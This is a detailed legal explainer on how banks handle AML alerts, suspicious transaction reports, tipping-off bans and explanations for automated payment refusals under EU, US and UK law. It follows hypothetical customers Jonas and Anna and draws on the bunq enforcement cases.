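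The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows, in a single notice that also withdrew other documents (CFPB 2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawn circulars interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender with an opaque model is therefore still not exempt, although the official statement that complexity is no defence no longer stands. Neither circular dealt with declined payments, so their withdrawal makes almost no difference to payment fraud scores.

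## From an alert to a suspicious transaction report

Anna can make these demands of her bank as an ordinary customer whose payment went wrong. But the bank may come to see the holder of the three-week-old account, who received money from eleven strangers and forwarded it each evening, as a criminal. It then has to report its findings to the FIU and usually can't tell him that it has.

Call him Jonas. Suppose that on Monday 6 September 2027, about eight weeks after the AMLR begins to apply, a twelfth stranger sends him 900 euros, the same amount as the other eleven. That evening the bank's money-laundering model scores his account at 0.91, above its threshold of 0.70, and raises an alert. An analyst has to review it, and the bank's reporting officer has to decide whether to report Jonas. (The AMLR calls this person the compliance officer and UK law the nominated officer.)

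| | EU, under the AMLR | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a bank must report | It knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect crime, whatever the amount | It knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, generally from $5,000 | It knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to, whatever the amount |
| Deadline | Promptly | 30 calendar days after detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect | As soon as practicable |
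| Record of a decision not to report | Required | Not required | Industry guidance expects one |
| The payment in the meantime | The bank holds it until it has reported, then up to three working days for the FIU's instructions | No general duty to hold it | The bank holds it until the authorities consent or the time limit passes |

Until July 2027, national laws based on the 2015 directive apply in the EU. They also require prompt reports.

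### The queue

Article 26 of the AMLR requires a bank to monitor its customers' transactions and pick out those that need a closer look, but sets no deadline for reviewing an alert. Article 69 says only that banks should, where necessary, give priority to urgent transactions and to the main risks in their country.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA, 2026) published draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 3 September. Under the draft, banks should assess alerts without undue delay and in order of risk, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. The final version was due in the last quarter of 2026. An overview that AMLA (2026) updated on 4 September still listed both the guidelines and the standard format for suspicion reports under Article 69 as drafts.

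Small shortfalls in staff cause long delays. If a bank raises 300 alerts a day and its analysts clear 280, the backlog reaches 5,000 alerts after 250 working days, and a new alert waits about 18 working days unless someone moves it up the queue. The bank should therefore record when it raised each alert, its priority, and when an analyst opened it.

Payment firms' main objection to the draft is that it might require them to check payments before executing them. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) says that most providers check transactions mainly afterwards, because holding payments while analysts work through alerts would delay legitimate customers. The association fears that paragraph 61, which refers to a firm's ability to assess or intervene, could oblige firms to check in advance any payment they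 are technically able to stop.

Jonas's case partly supports the association's position, since the transfers look suspicious only as a series. But by the twelfth transfer the bank had the whole series on file and could have checked it before the money left again. The association's own proposal to combine checks before and after execution would allow this.

### What the analyst writes down

The most detailed public account of what a supervisor expects in an alert file comes from the case of bunq, a Dutch online bank. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, fined bunq 2.6 million euros for inadequate monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision of 14 October 2025 on bunq's objection, upheld the fine. DNB found shortcomings in 24 of the 36 customer files it reviewed and based the fine on four of them, all for high-risk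 customers.

bunq's system combined handwritten rules with machine learning. Its analysts reviewed some alerts one by one and others in batches, and they chose the reason for closing an alert from a fixed list. DNB found several faults in the resulting records:

- Analysts had closed alerts with no explanation, or with one that did not fit the payment. One note said that the customer used the account for "regular business expenses", but the payments were incoming.
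- Large numbers of alerts, some from the first half of 2021, were still waiting for a customer's reply in the middle of 2022.
- bunq had reported one round-sum payment to the Dutch FIU but not another to or from the same party, and the notes did not explain the difference.
- The alert numbers in the lists bunq submitted with its objection did not match those it had given inspectors earlier, so DNB could not tell which alerts belonged to which batch.

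bunq argued that a gap in the records does not prove that nobody reviewed the alert, and that keeping records is a separate duty under Dutch law. DNB replied that a file has to show the monitoring took place and that the bank bears the risk if it does not. A bank that reviews alerts in batches therefore needs to store the list of alerts in each batch, the reason for grouping them and the conclusion, and it should never renumber them.

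bunq also objected that it was a gatekeeper and not a detective agency, and that DNB had spent far longer on four files than any analyst could. DNB denied that its standards were unrealistic, since it asked for depth only where the risk was high. That seems fair for the payments that contradicted their own notes, which anyone reading the two together would have noticed.

An analyst could close Jonas's alert with a phrase from a list, such as "activity consistent with profile". A useful note would be longer:

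> The customer has received twelve transfers of 900 euros from twelve people since 16 August. He forwarded the first eleven to one account abroad within hours. He says he is collecting money for a group trip, but the travel agency he named is not in the trade register. None of the senders shares his address or employer. The case was passed to the reporting officer on 7 September at 11:20.

The note does not mention the score of 0.91. The analyst used the score to find the case, and the facts in the note would justify suspicion even if the bank had no model.

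### Closing an alert

The draft EU guidelines let software close alerts, but only if the automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other significant risk. This seems to rule out closing an alert just because the queue is long or the customer's previous alerts were false alarms. Under the draft, a program could close Jonas's alert if, for example, it found that the twelve senders were his flatmates paying their share of the rent and that he was forwarding the money to their landlord. The bank should log the program's version and the facts the program relied on, as it would for an analyst's decision.

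The AMLR requires a record of an assessment even when it does not lead to a report. US banks have no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN (2025), the US financial intelligence unit, in answers to frequently asked questions issued jointly with the banking regulators on 9 October 2025. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

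FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006 without requiring them. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley had acknowledged the industry's complaint that it had to document these decisions in ever more detail.

FinCEN gave similar relief for customers a bank has already reported. In 2000 it suggested reporting continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a duty to review the customer again after each report. FinCEN now says a bank doesn't need a separate review if its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch such activity. A bank that prefers to keep the 90-day schedule can file its first report within 30 days of detecting the facts, and a second within 150 days of detection, covering the 90 days after the first report.

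The answers do not change the underlying rules. One of these, the programme rule, requires a bank to have internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and ongoing customer due diligence. FinCEN proposed adding a compulsory risk assessment in July 2024 and replaced that proposal with a new one in 2026. The existing rule applies until a final version takes effect.

A bank that operates on both sides of the Atlantic will probably find it simplest to record every alert closure everywhere. Recording closures also protects an American bank, because examiners can still ask why it missed a case.

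### The reporting officer's decision

Jonas's case reaches the reporting officer on 7 September. In the UK, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require this officer to consider an internal report alongside the other information the firm holds, and to decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. Under the industry's guidance, an officer who decides not to file a suspicious transaction report should record the material considered.

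In the US, the time limit for reporting starts when the bank detects facts that may justify a report. According to the manual that American bank examiners use, this is the point in the review when the bank knows or has reason to suspect that the activity meets the definition of suspicious activity, not when the software raises the alert. If the bank reached that point on 7 September, it would have until 7 October to file the report.

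The AMLR's "promptly" is less exact. *Peilmoment in kader van meldingsplicht ongebruikelijke transacties*, by Affourtit, discusses a Rotterdam court's ruling of 28 April 2022 on similar Dutch wording. The report is due without delay once the person first handling the case, or the compliance officer, has judged that there is reason to suspect money laundering. On this approach, the time for reporting could run from the analyst's note at 11:20, and a bank that then waited a month for a second opinion would be late. The audit trail should therefore show when each person reached a conclusion, as well as when the bank sent the report.

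The officer sends the report to the FIU of the country where the bank is established. The FIU can ask for more information, and under Article 69 the bank generally has five working days to answer, or less than 24 hours in urgent cases. These short deadlines are a practical reason to keep the transactions, the analyst's notes and the customer's replies together in one file.

### The last 900 euros

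Jonas still has the twelfth payment and will probably try to forward it. Article 71 of the AMLR bars a bank from executing a transaction that it knows or suspects is linked to the proceeds of crime until it has reported the suspicion and followed any instructions from the FIU. If the bank reports on Wednesday 8 September and hears nothing from the FIU, it may assess the risk and make the payment after Monday 13 September, the third working day.

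In the UK, the bank would ask the National Crime Agency, which houses the UK's FIU, for consent to proceed. The agency would have seven working days to respond, until Friday 17 September. If it refused, the bank would have to hold the money for another 31 days, a period a court can extend. American law has no general equivalent, so a bank there can make the payment and report it afterwards.

An instant transfer leaves no time for these steps. If Jonas orders one at 22:00 on 6 September, after the model has raised the alert but before anyone has read it, the bank has ten seconds to complete the transfer. Article 71 allows the bank to make the payment if holding it is impossible or would hinder the pursuit of the suspects, but the bank must inform the FIU immediately afterwards. The duty to hold a payment applies only if the bank "knows or suspects", so it applies here only if a bank can suspect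 something that none of its employees has looked at.

### What it means to suspect

The AMLR does not define suspicion, but it lists what a suspicion should be based on, such as the customer, the size and pattern of the transactions, the links between them and the origin of the money. English courts have defined the term.

In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* (2006), a mobile phone trading company asked its bank to make a payment. The bank suspected that the money came from crime, reported its suspicion and refused to pay while it waited for consent. The company asked for a court order to make the bank pay. The Court of Appeal refused, because a bank does not break its contract by declining to do something that would be a crime.

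The court took its definition from a recent criminal case, *R v Da Silva*. A person suspects if they think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough. The suspicion need not be reasonable, because it is a fact about someone's state of mind. The court accepted the bank's statement, made through its lawyers, that it had a suspicion, and saw no point in cross-examining the employee at that stage.

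In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, Jayesh Shah sued for damages after the bank delayed several of his payments in 2006 and 2007 while it waited for consent. He claimed that the delays had led to losses of more than 300 million dollars in Zimbabwe. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that he could require the bank to prove at trial that it had suspected him, and that its lawyer's statement was not enough. In 2011 the court let the bank black out the names of the junior employees who had raised concerns, because the case depended on what the reporting officer had thought. Shah lost at trial in 2012, after the judge believed the officer's evidence.

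The bank therefore had to prove what one person thought about each of several payments more than five years earlier. This is much easier if the reporting officer writes down the facts and the conclusion on the day. If the file contained only a score and a click on "report", the officer would have to explain from memory what they had suspected.

The English threshold for suspicion is low, but the cases require someone to think, after looking at the facts, that crime is a real possibility. Anna's payment had roughly a 4% chance of being fraudulent, which is not fanciful, but that probability alone does not amount to suspicion. If it did, a bank would have to report and hold almost everything its models flag.

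American law sets a higher bar for when a pattern of transactions must be reported. According to FinCEN's 2025 answers, cash transactions just under 10,000 dollars, the threshold for a separate currency report, do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer chose the amounts to avoid the currency report.

### Can a machine suspect?

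Under the English definition, a risk score can't itself be a suspicion, because a suspicion is a thought and the courts have looked for it in a person. UK regulations also require an individual to act as reporting officer and make the reporting decision. A score of 0.91 without reasons resembles the vague feeling of unease that *Da Silva* ruled insufficient, though it is more precise.

The opposite argument starts from the wording of the AMLR, under which the bank itself "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect". A company has no mind either, but the law routinely attributes to it what its staff or systems have registered. If a bank trusts its model enough to freeze accounts, its claim to have suspected nothing can look odd. American regulators have accepted some automation. In a 2019 letter, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told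 a bank that it could automate much of its work on reports about cash payments kept below the limit. The 2025 answers leave that letter in place.

The phrase "reasonable grounds to suspect" makes the dispute less important for reporting, because such grounds can exist even if nobody has thought about them. Twelve identical payments from strangers, all forwarded within hours, probably provide them as soon as the bank records the payments, and the alert shows that the bank had the means to notice. If Jonas's alert goes unread for six weeks, the bank can be late with its report even if no employee ever suspected him. Article 71 omits the phrase, so the bank has a better defence for having let his instant transfer through on the first evening.

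It would be risky for a bank to rely on that difference. A firm that leaves alerts unread so that it never "suspects" anything is failing in its duty to monitor. In the bunq case, DNB treated that duty as depending on the quality of the review.

### Article 76(5), phrase by phrase

Article 76(5) of the AMLR allows banks to use automated processes and AI for decisions, subject to conditions (European Union, *Article 76 Processing of personal data*, 2024). Points (a) and (b) limit the data and require human involvement. Point (c), on explanations and challenges, concerns what the customer may learn.

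| Phrase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "decisions resulting from automated processes", or from "processes involving AI systems" | Decisions by a machine alone and probably also decisions that a person bases on a model's output, so it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR |
| "the data processed by such systems" | The model's inputs, and possibly its training data |
| "data obtained pursuant to Chapter III" | Customer due diligence, the checks on who customers are, what they do and how they use their accounts |
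| "enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship" | Opening an account, rejecting an applicant, and keeping or ending an account |
| "occasional transaction" | A one-off transaction for someone who has no continuing relationship with the firm |
| "increase or decrease the extent of the customer due diligence measures" | Asking a customer for more or less information, or checking the customer more or less closely |
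| "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" | A person must check both the facts and whether the measure fits them |

The data covered by point (a) must include a bank's own payment records, because Article 26, which is in Chapter III, requires the bank to examine those payments. A strict reading of "obtained pursuant to Chapter III" would exclude those records, since the bank holds them because it makes payments and not because of money-laundering law.

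Other inputs are more doubtful. The bank collects data on Jonas's phone and login sessions to authenticate him and prevent fraud. Warnings that banks exchange through information-sharing partnerships and earlier suspicion reports fall under a different chapter. If point (a) also covers training data, it creates a serious problem, because most of these models learn from past cases that ended in a report, and reports come under Chapter V. A bank can plausibly argue that the running system processes only the inputs and that the labels were used earlier to build it, but no court has ruled on this.

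Many banks want to combine fraud and money-laundering detection in one model, since criminals use the same mule accounts for both. The PSR allows a fraud model to use device data, but point (a) probably does not allow it in a model that feeds decisions under the AMLR. A bank that combines the two should therefore be able to run the money-laundering part without device data. Article 76 also prohibits using data processed under the AMLR for commercial purposes, so the bank could not reuse Jonas's score to set the price of a loan.

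Point (b) requires human intervention in every decision on its list, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives it only to customers who ask. If a program closes Jonas's account overnight, the bank can't satisfy point (b) by relying on his right to complain. The text does not say that a person must intervene before the decision takes effect, but it would be hard to ensure that a closure is appropriate after the customer has lost the account.

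The phrase about due diligence may affect more systems than banks expect. Article 20 lists ongoing monitoring among the due diligence measures. Suppose that after one alert the software automatically lowers Jonas's threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 for six months. This arguably increases the extent of his monitoring, so a person would have to approve it. The same would apply to software that moves customers from "medium" to "low" risk and so reduces the checks on them. A bank could reply that it sets the rule in advance for all customers and only the inputs change, but that reasoning would exempt every automated decision from human approval.

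### An ordinary payment is not on the list

Jonas's payments are not occasional transactions, because he has an account with the bank. Refusing one does not start, refuse or end a relationship, or change the bank's due diligence on him. Point (b) therefore allows a machine to suspend or refuse an ordinary payment by an existing customer without human intervention.

This is probably deliberate, because the legislators listed transactions for people without an account and could easily have added payments by account holders. They also knew that an instant transfer leaves no time for a person to act. The bank still has to meet the data condition in point (a), and the customer keeps the rights in point (c).

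The bank may still need human review, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a refusal with significant effects. The bank can argue that Article 76(5) of the AMLR is the law authorising the automated decision, but under the SCHUFA judgment that law must also contain suitable safeguards. For ordinary payments, the AMLR provides only the explanation and the right to challenge in point (c), and that right would have little value if no person dealt with the challenge.

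Repeated refusals can also amount to a decision on the list. If software refuses every payment Jonas orders for three weeks, he has an account in name only, and the bank has in effect decided not to maintain the relationship. A bank could guard against this by sending the case to a person after a fixed number of refusals, or as soon as a block covers the whole account.

If a machine can't form a suspicion, its refusal of Jonas's payment does not yet count as the refusal that Article 71 requires. Until an employee has reviewed the case, the bank would have to rely on its contract with Jonas to refuse the payment, and it should check that the contract allows this.

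None of this applies to Anna's payment, which her bank stopped to protect her from fraud.

### What the Dutch court allowed

DNB and bunq had been to court over data-driven methods before DNB fined bunq over its alert files. In 2019, DNB had instructed bunq to change how it examined its customers. bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile" based on customer data and AI, such as a person aged 18 to 60 who made up to 150 payments a month and had a balance of no more than 10,000 euros. DNB thought bunq still had to find out what each customer wanted the account for.

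On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, largely sided with bunq on this point. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that the law prescribes a result and leaves the method to the bank, so bunq could use the profile to establish the purpose of the relationship and monitor transactions against it. The tribunal upheld other parts of the instruction. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists bunq's failures to investigate where customers' money came from, establish who ultimately owned its business customers, and apply the stricter checks for politicians and other prominent people.

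The ruling means that a Dutch supervisor can't reject a method merely because it relies on data analysis, but it doesn't show that the method works. Jonas would fit bunq's regular profile because he made 23 payments in three weeks and his balance never exceeded 900 euros. The 2025 decision depended on results of this kind. For example, bunq's system had raised no alert for one young customer whose payments DNB found striking.

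DNB also used machine learning to help choose which private customers' files to inspect. Its method, an isolation forest, picks out unusual records. bunq complained of bias and an opaque model. DNB replied, much as banks do about their own alerts, that its staff had made the final selection.

The AMLA draft's position is similar to the tribunal's. Monitoring can be manual or automated if it is explainable, tested, documented and proportionate to the firm's risks, and using AI does not in itself show that the monitoring works. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to state clearly that firms must consider such tools but need not adopt them. It notes that paragraph 90 does not require full technical interpretability, and asks AMLA to confirm that a firm can explain a purchased tool without access to its source code or training data.

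Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, asked AMLA for a complete ban on automated risk profiling in the fight against crime. It points to research and official findings that Dutch banks discriminated against people with foreign-sounding names, and argues that monitoring should focus on a small group of high-risk customers. This evidence is a strong reason to test models for discrimination. But a ban would be hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor millions of payments, and handwritten rules can discriminate too.

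### How many alerts become reports

Few public figures cover the whole path from alert to report. The best known come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, which surveyed 19 institutions about their activity in 2017. Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4% of the number of alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all of them, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The survey is old, its sponsor wanted lighter rules, and law enforcement can use a report without telling the bank.

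The Central Bank of Ireland's figures for Coinbase Europe imply about one suspicious transaction report for every 94 transactions that the repaired rules flagged. One report can cover many transactions, so the share of flagged transactions that proved suspicious may have been higher than 1 in 94.

Banks in the Netherlands reported almost 250,000 unusual transactions in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, a study by the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer. These figures are not comparable with those of other countries because Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions, a wider category than suspicious ones. Privacy First cites the study as showing no evidence that banks' checks are effective. The study's title means "consequences great, benefits unknown", which is a criticism of the measurement as much as of the checks.

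Supervisors' penalties push the number of reports up, because banks have paid heavily for reporting too little and an unnecessary report costs them far less. DNB fined ABN AMRO 8.5 million euros for breaching its monitoring duty between September 2023 and September 2024, according to its *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank*.

The gains that banks attribute to machine learning are large, but the banks measured them themselves.

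| Bank | Reported gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC, with a model developed with Google | Two to four times as much suspicious activity found, with about 60% fewer alerts | HSBC and its supplier |
| OCBC | 89% of mule alerts confirmed, up from 61% | The bank's own team |

If HSBC's figures are right, each alert became five to ten times as likely to reveal suspicious activity. If 4% of alerts revealed it before, 20% to 40% would have done so afterwards. The figures can't show how much laundering the model still misses, because nobody knows the total.

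Banks can estimate part of the suspicious activity they miss by having analysts review a sample of cases that raised no alert. A paper by NVB, the Dutch Banking Association, on machine learning in monitoring covers this kind of sampling, as well as precision (the share of alerts that prove justified) and recall (the share of all suspicious activity that the system catches). If a bank with 100,000 unflagged accounts checked 1,000 at random and found two suspicious ones, it would estimate that it was missing about 200, though with only two found, the true number could easily be 50 or 700.

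A model that learns only from cases that became reports can also miss what the analysts missed. Using data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, Jullum, Løland and colleagues found in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020) that a model can perform worse if its developers leave out alerts that analysts investigated but did not report, or ordinary transactions that nobody investigated. FinCEN now allows American banks to close alerts without explaining why, but a bank's developers will still need to know which alerts it investigated before closing and which it closed unread.

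## What the customer may not be told

Suppose that in September 2027 Jonas's bank refuses to forward his last 900 euros and reports him to the FIU. He asks why the payment failed. Payments law generally requires the bank to give reasons, but money-laundering law forbids it to tell him that it suspects him and has reported him. An employee who told him would be tipping him off. A customer who knows about a report can empty other accounts, destroy records and warn accomplices before the police act.

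### What the bans cover

Until July 2027, national laws based on the 2015 directive forbid EU banks to reveal a report or an analysis of possible money laundering. After that, Article 73 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024), also forbids them to reveal that they are assessing, or have assessed, a customer's transactions for suspicious activity. The ban has no end date and still applies if the analyst clears the customer.

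The article also covers an analysis that "may be" carried out. The sensible reading is that a bank may describe its monitoring in general but may not reveal that it has examined a particular customer. A literal reading would stop a bank from telling customers that it checks payments for money laundering at all, but Article 76 requires banks that process sensitive data for these checks to tell their customers so.

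On certain conditions, banks may speak to the authorities, to companies in their own group and to other banks involved in the same transaction. Lawyers and accountants may also try to talk a client out of a crime, but banks have no such exception. This is a problem because some money mules don't understand what they are doing and might stop if the bank explained it.

| | EU, under the AMLR | US | UK |
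|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank must hide | An assessment for suspicion, a report, or a laundering analysis | A report, and any information that would reveal one | A report, or an investigation that is under way or planned |
| Must the disclosure be likely to harm an investigation? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison sentence | Depends on national law | Normally five years | Two years |

American banks may still disclose the facts, transactions and documents behind a suspicious activity report. When FinCEN revised its confidentiality rules in 2010, it explained that banks should also keep secret that they have not filed a report. If banks could tell customers when there was no report, customers could infer from a refusal to answer that there was one.

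The British offence is narrower because it depends on whether a disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. In 2018 the High Court let the barrister James Lonsdale inspect reports that NatWest had mentioned in its defence to a lawsuit over frozen accounts. The bank had not shown that inspection would prejudice an investigation.

### Which rule gives way in the EU

Article 65 of the Council of the European Union's text of the PSR lifts the duty to give reasons where another law prohibits notifying the customer, as Article 73 of the AMLR does.

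Article 76(5)(c) of the AMLR gives customers its right to an explanation and a challenge "except in relation to a report" under Article 69.

Lawyers could read that exception in two ways. On a wide reading, it also covers refusals and account closures that follow from a report, so Jonas could challenge none of them. On a narrow reading, he can't challenge the report itself, but he can still contest the closure of his account, and the bank leaves anything that Article 73 protects out of its answer. The narrow reading seems better, because Article 73 already keeps the report secret and an employee can check Jonas's receipts for the group trip without telling him anything. The bank could not fully explain the result of that review to him, but the review might still correct a mistake.

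If Jonas's bank returned the twelfth payment, it could give the sender's bank its reasons within the limits of Article 73, but the sender would hear only of "measures aimed at fraud prevention". The PSR does not provide for any notice to Jonas.

### Anna's payment as fraud and as laundering

Move Anna's payment to a night in November 2029, when both regulations should apply. In one version, the bank suspects that a thief is using her account. It may tell her so, and within ten seconds it sends this notice:

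> We have not made your instant transfer of 4,800 euros, ordered at 23:40. It resembles payments that thieves make from other people's accounts because you have not paid this person before, you are using a new phone, it is late, and the amount is much more than you usually send. The money is still in your account. If you ordered this payment, you can call us at any time. You can also ask an employee to review the decision, or complain.

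In the other version, six strangers sent Anna 800 euros each that afternoon. An analyst has already passed her account to the reporting officer when she orders the transfer. The bank suspects her, so it has to hold the payment, and its notice is shorter:

> We have not made your instant transfer of 4,800 euros, ordered at 23:40. The money is still in your account. You can call us at any time, ask an employee to review the decision, or complain.

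The bank may tell Anna that the payment failed, because she can see that for herself. It should not invent a technical fault, since the PSR lets it withhold its reasons but not give false ones. A false fraud warning would also cause trouble the next day, when she confirmed her phone and the bank still refused the payment.

### How a missing reason gives the suspicion away

Suppose that in one month a bank refuses 1,070 payments for suspected fraud and 30 for suspected money laundering. If it sends a shorter notice in the laundering cases, anyone who has seen both notices can tell what the short one means.

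| Who gets reasons | Short notices after fraud refusals | Short notices after laundering refusals | Chance that a short notice means suspected laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer in a fraud case | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Nine in ten customers in fraud cases | 107 | 30 | 22% |
| Nobody | 1,070 | 30 | 3% |

Secrecy works best when the bank gives no customer a reason. The PSR rules that out, because it requires the bank to give reasons unless the law prohibits the notice, and no law prohibits it in an ordinary fraud case. The bank must therefore give honest customers their reasons, so its silence towards the others reveals more.

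A bank has a few lawful ways to reduce the problem. If its fraud model would have refused the payment anyway, the bank can truthfully give the model's reasons, provided the audit trail shows that the fraud check ran and led to a refusal by itself. The bank can also routinely ask every customer about incoming money that fits a certain pattern, before anyone suspects a crime. If it believes that asking would tip off the customer, international standards let it skip the questions and report its suspicion.

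Another option, where Article 71 of the AMLR allows it, is to make the payment and inform the FIU afterwards. Anna would notice nothing, but the 4,800 euros might never be recovered, and the six strangers may be victims.

Fees can also reveal the suspicion. The PSR bans charging for a refusal only when fraud is suspected, so if a bank charges for other refusals, a customer who isn't charged could infer that the bank suspects fraud. It is safer not to charge for any refusal.

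### Keeping the suspicion file apart

Much tipping off would probably be accidental, for example when a call-centre employee reads out a note on the screen. No EU article requires separate databases, but the ban on tipping off is hard to obey without them.

| Store | What it holds | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Inputs, fraud score, rules, fraud reasons and the action taken | Fraud investigators and auditors; customer service sees the action only |
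| Customer correspondence | Notices exactly as sent, questions and replies | Customer service |
| Suspicion file | Money-laundering score, alert, analyst's notes, the decision and any report | The reporting officer's team, and supervisors on request |

Links should run only from the suspicion file to the payment record. The suspicion file can list payment numbers and hold copies of the transactions, so the bank can still answer the FIU on time. The payment record should have no field such as "report filed", because even when empty it would reveal whether a report had been filed. Customer service should see the same action code for every refused payment.

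The program that writes reasons must not have access to the suspicion file. If an earlier report were an input to the fraud model, a program that ranks inputs by Shapley value could list it as a reason code. A chatbot that drew on all three stores could reveal it to the customer.

American courts separate documents in a similar way. In *Cotton v. PrivateBank* (2002), a federal court in Illinois distinguished ordinary business records, which a bank must produce in a lawsuit, from drafts and other work on a suspicious activity report, which it must not disclose. Mixing the two in one document makes it harder for a bank to hand over the part it must produce.

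Under a directive that accompanies the AMLR, FIUs must also protect the identity of those who report and must not disclose the source of a report when they answer other authorities (Springlex, *Article 36 Confidentiality of reporting*, 2024).

### Access requests

A customer could try to get the bank's file through a data protection request, since a note that they may be laundering money is personal data. But Article 23 of the GDPR lets lawmakers restrict access where this is necessary and proportionate, for example to prevent crime. The EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive requires member states to restrict access to data if releasing it would obstruct a bank's anti-money-laundering work or an investigation. In the UK, a bank may withhold data to the extent that releasing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, so it has to judge each request separately.

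Under the restriction, a suspected customer such as Jonas can still get his transactions, contact details and correspondence, and probably his fraud scores.

A reply with a gap can tip off a customer under suspicion, just as a brief notice can. To avoid this, a bank can include the same sentence in every reply, saying that it may have left out information the law protects. It can also omit money-laundering scores and alerts for all customers, including those it has never suspected. A customer with a low score, such as 0.02, could object that hiding it prevents no crime. The bank would answer, as FinCEN did in 2010, that secrecy works only if everyone gets the same reply. It is unclear whether an EU court would find withholding the scores from everyone proportionate.

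According to the recitals of the 2015 directive, Jonas can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed his data lawfully, and the authority may tell him the result without showing him the data.

### Would reasons teach fraudsters?

Banks also have their own reason to withhold explanations, since these help criminals evade the model. Some research supports this. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone who can query a model and see its exact scores can often copy it. Five scores would be enough to copy the model at Anna's bank, one for a payment with none of the four factors and one for each factor alone. A payment with none of the factors scores 0.0025, or log-odds of −6.0. A payment with only a new payee scores 0.027, or log-odds of −3.6. The difference, 2.4, is the weight of the new-payee factor. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien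 Gambs made close copies of models using only counterfactual explanations.

People also act on what they learn. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight paid participants according to how they used their phones. Participants who knew the payment rule changed their phone use to earn more.

None of these experiments involved bank fraud, where a gang can lose an account with each query. A gang can also learn a lot from refusals alone. If a limit lies between 0 and 4,800 euros, the gang could try 2,400 euros first, keep halving the remaining range, and find the limit to within 10 euros in nine payments. Withholding reasons doesn't hinder this search, but blocking an account after a few refusals does.

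The PSR lists the kinds of data that a fraud model may use, so a gang learns little from "we do not recognise your phone" that it couldn't read in the law. "Much more than you usually send" is specific enough for Anna to confirm or dispute but, unlike an exact limit, doesn't show a thief how much to send. Reasons without limits still reveal something, since a gang with fifty accounts could notice when the bank starts to weigh a new factor. The bank can counter this by retraining the model and checking some payments at random.

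The legislators seem to have preferred this compromise to letting banks say nothing. Under Article 42 of the PSR, a bank that blocks an outside app from reading accounts or starting payments may withhold its reasons from the customer if disclosing them would "compromise objectively justified security reasons". Article 65 has no such wording, so a bank can't withhold all its reasons from Anna on the grounds that fraudsters might learn from them. It can only choose how to phrase them, and claim protection for trade secrets where the GDPR applies.

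### Accounts closed without reasons

Someone whom a bank wrongly suspects can lose an account, fail to open another and never learn why. In 2023 the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of the British politician Nigel Farage. Early press reports blamed a lack of money, but Farage used an access request to obtain an internal file that also discussed his views. The case had nothing to do with money laundering, but it showed that banks can withhold poor reasons as well as lawful ones.

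According to the law firm TLT, high-profile account closures and concern about financial exclusion led to new UK rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises payment firms, had published a review of closures in September 2023 and a follow-up a year later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), the main defect of the old law was that it did not require firms to explain a closure, and customers were unlikely to understand why it had happened.

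The new rules are in HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026. They apply to open-ended contracts that customers enter into on or after that date.

| | Contract from before 28 April 2026 | Contract from 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two months | 90 days |
| Reasons | Not generally required | Detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand the closure |
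| Complaints | No general duty to mention them in the notice | The notice must explain how to complain, including any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

Larger companies can agree to opt out of these rules. HM Treasury expects the rules to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years. It predicts a better experience for customers who lose an account, but at most a minor boost to economic confidence.

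The notice rules do not protect customers like Jonas. Other legal duties, such as the ban on tipping off, override the rules where they conflict. A firm also need not send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with serious crime. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered the threshold after the industry argued that the original test was too hard to meet alongside financial crime law.

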